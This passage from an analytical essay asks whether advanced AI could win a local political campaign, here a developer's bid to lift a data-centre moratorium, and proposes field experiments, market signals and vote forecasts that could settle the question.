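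Then the members have to agree to talk. Suppose one refuses to meet anyone from the developer and the other will meet only in public. The AI can prepare the developer's representative for the public meeting, listen to the questions and suggest answers, but the member who refused will hear the developer's case only from someone they trust. If that member privately uses an AI assistant to prepare for the vote, the assistant could matter more than the developer's whole campaign, and the company that made the assistant would control it, not the developer.

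Suppose the second member asks for a guarantee that the project won't raise household electricity bills. Someone at the company has to sign it, and the board has to accept the cost. If the board agrees to a range of terms in advance, the AI can adjust the offer during the meeting. Otherwise, even a brilliant negotiator has to ask for a pause, and another two-week approval would use up the time left before the vote.

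Trust takes the longest to build, and six weeks is too short for the member to see whether the company keeps its word. A bond like Perry's would reduce the need for trust, whether or not an AI thought of it.

Supporters of the research view could fairly object that six weeks is an artificial limit. A good strategist would have started when the council first adopted the moratorium, with a year to meet people, get the bond approved and find local allies. It might have noticed that this council could not be persuaded and gone to the next county or the state legislature. Planning ahead is a skill, and many delays that look unavoidable in the last six weeks result from poor planning earlier. But opponents, who already know their council, would have the same year to prepare.

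### What would tell the two views apart

Better scores in persuasion experiments wouldn't settle the question, because both sides expect them. Faster automation of AI research wouldn't settle it either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep improving, and they warned readers not to treat disappointment with GPT-5 as evidence for their view. An industry victory in Congress could also be misleading if it was mainly due to human lobbyists.

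A more informative test would compare successive AI models in real local campaigns, without training any of them on campaign records. Researchers could randomly assign the models to people who reply to a campaign's texts, and measure signatures and attendance at hearings as well as opinions. If newer models kept doing better, research ability would be carrying over into politics. If only models trained on earlier campaigns improved, Reed's argument would look much stronger.

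The market may provide similar evidence. If campaigns get the best results from whichever company has the most capable general model, political experience matters less than Reed thinks. If small vendors with records of years of conversations with voters keep beating the leading AI companies, those records must supply something the general models lack.

Forecasts would be cheaper to test. Before each council vote on a data centre, researchers could ask AI systems and experienced local reporters to predict how every member will vote. This would be a harder test than national elections, where both can rely on polls. The researchers could then ask a question closer to a campaign's real problem, such as which member would switch in return for a guarantee on bills. They could check the answer only if a developer made that offer, so they would need a developer willing to share its plans.

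The most striking evidence would be a town like Sunbury repealing its limit without new payments or guarantees. If the developer had also offered to cut household bills, that offer might explain the repeal. Sceptics would find the repeal much harder to explain if residents had changed their minds on the same terms, even though they had heard the opponents' full reply and knew that an AI was arguing for the developer.
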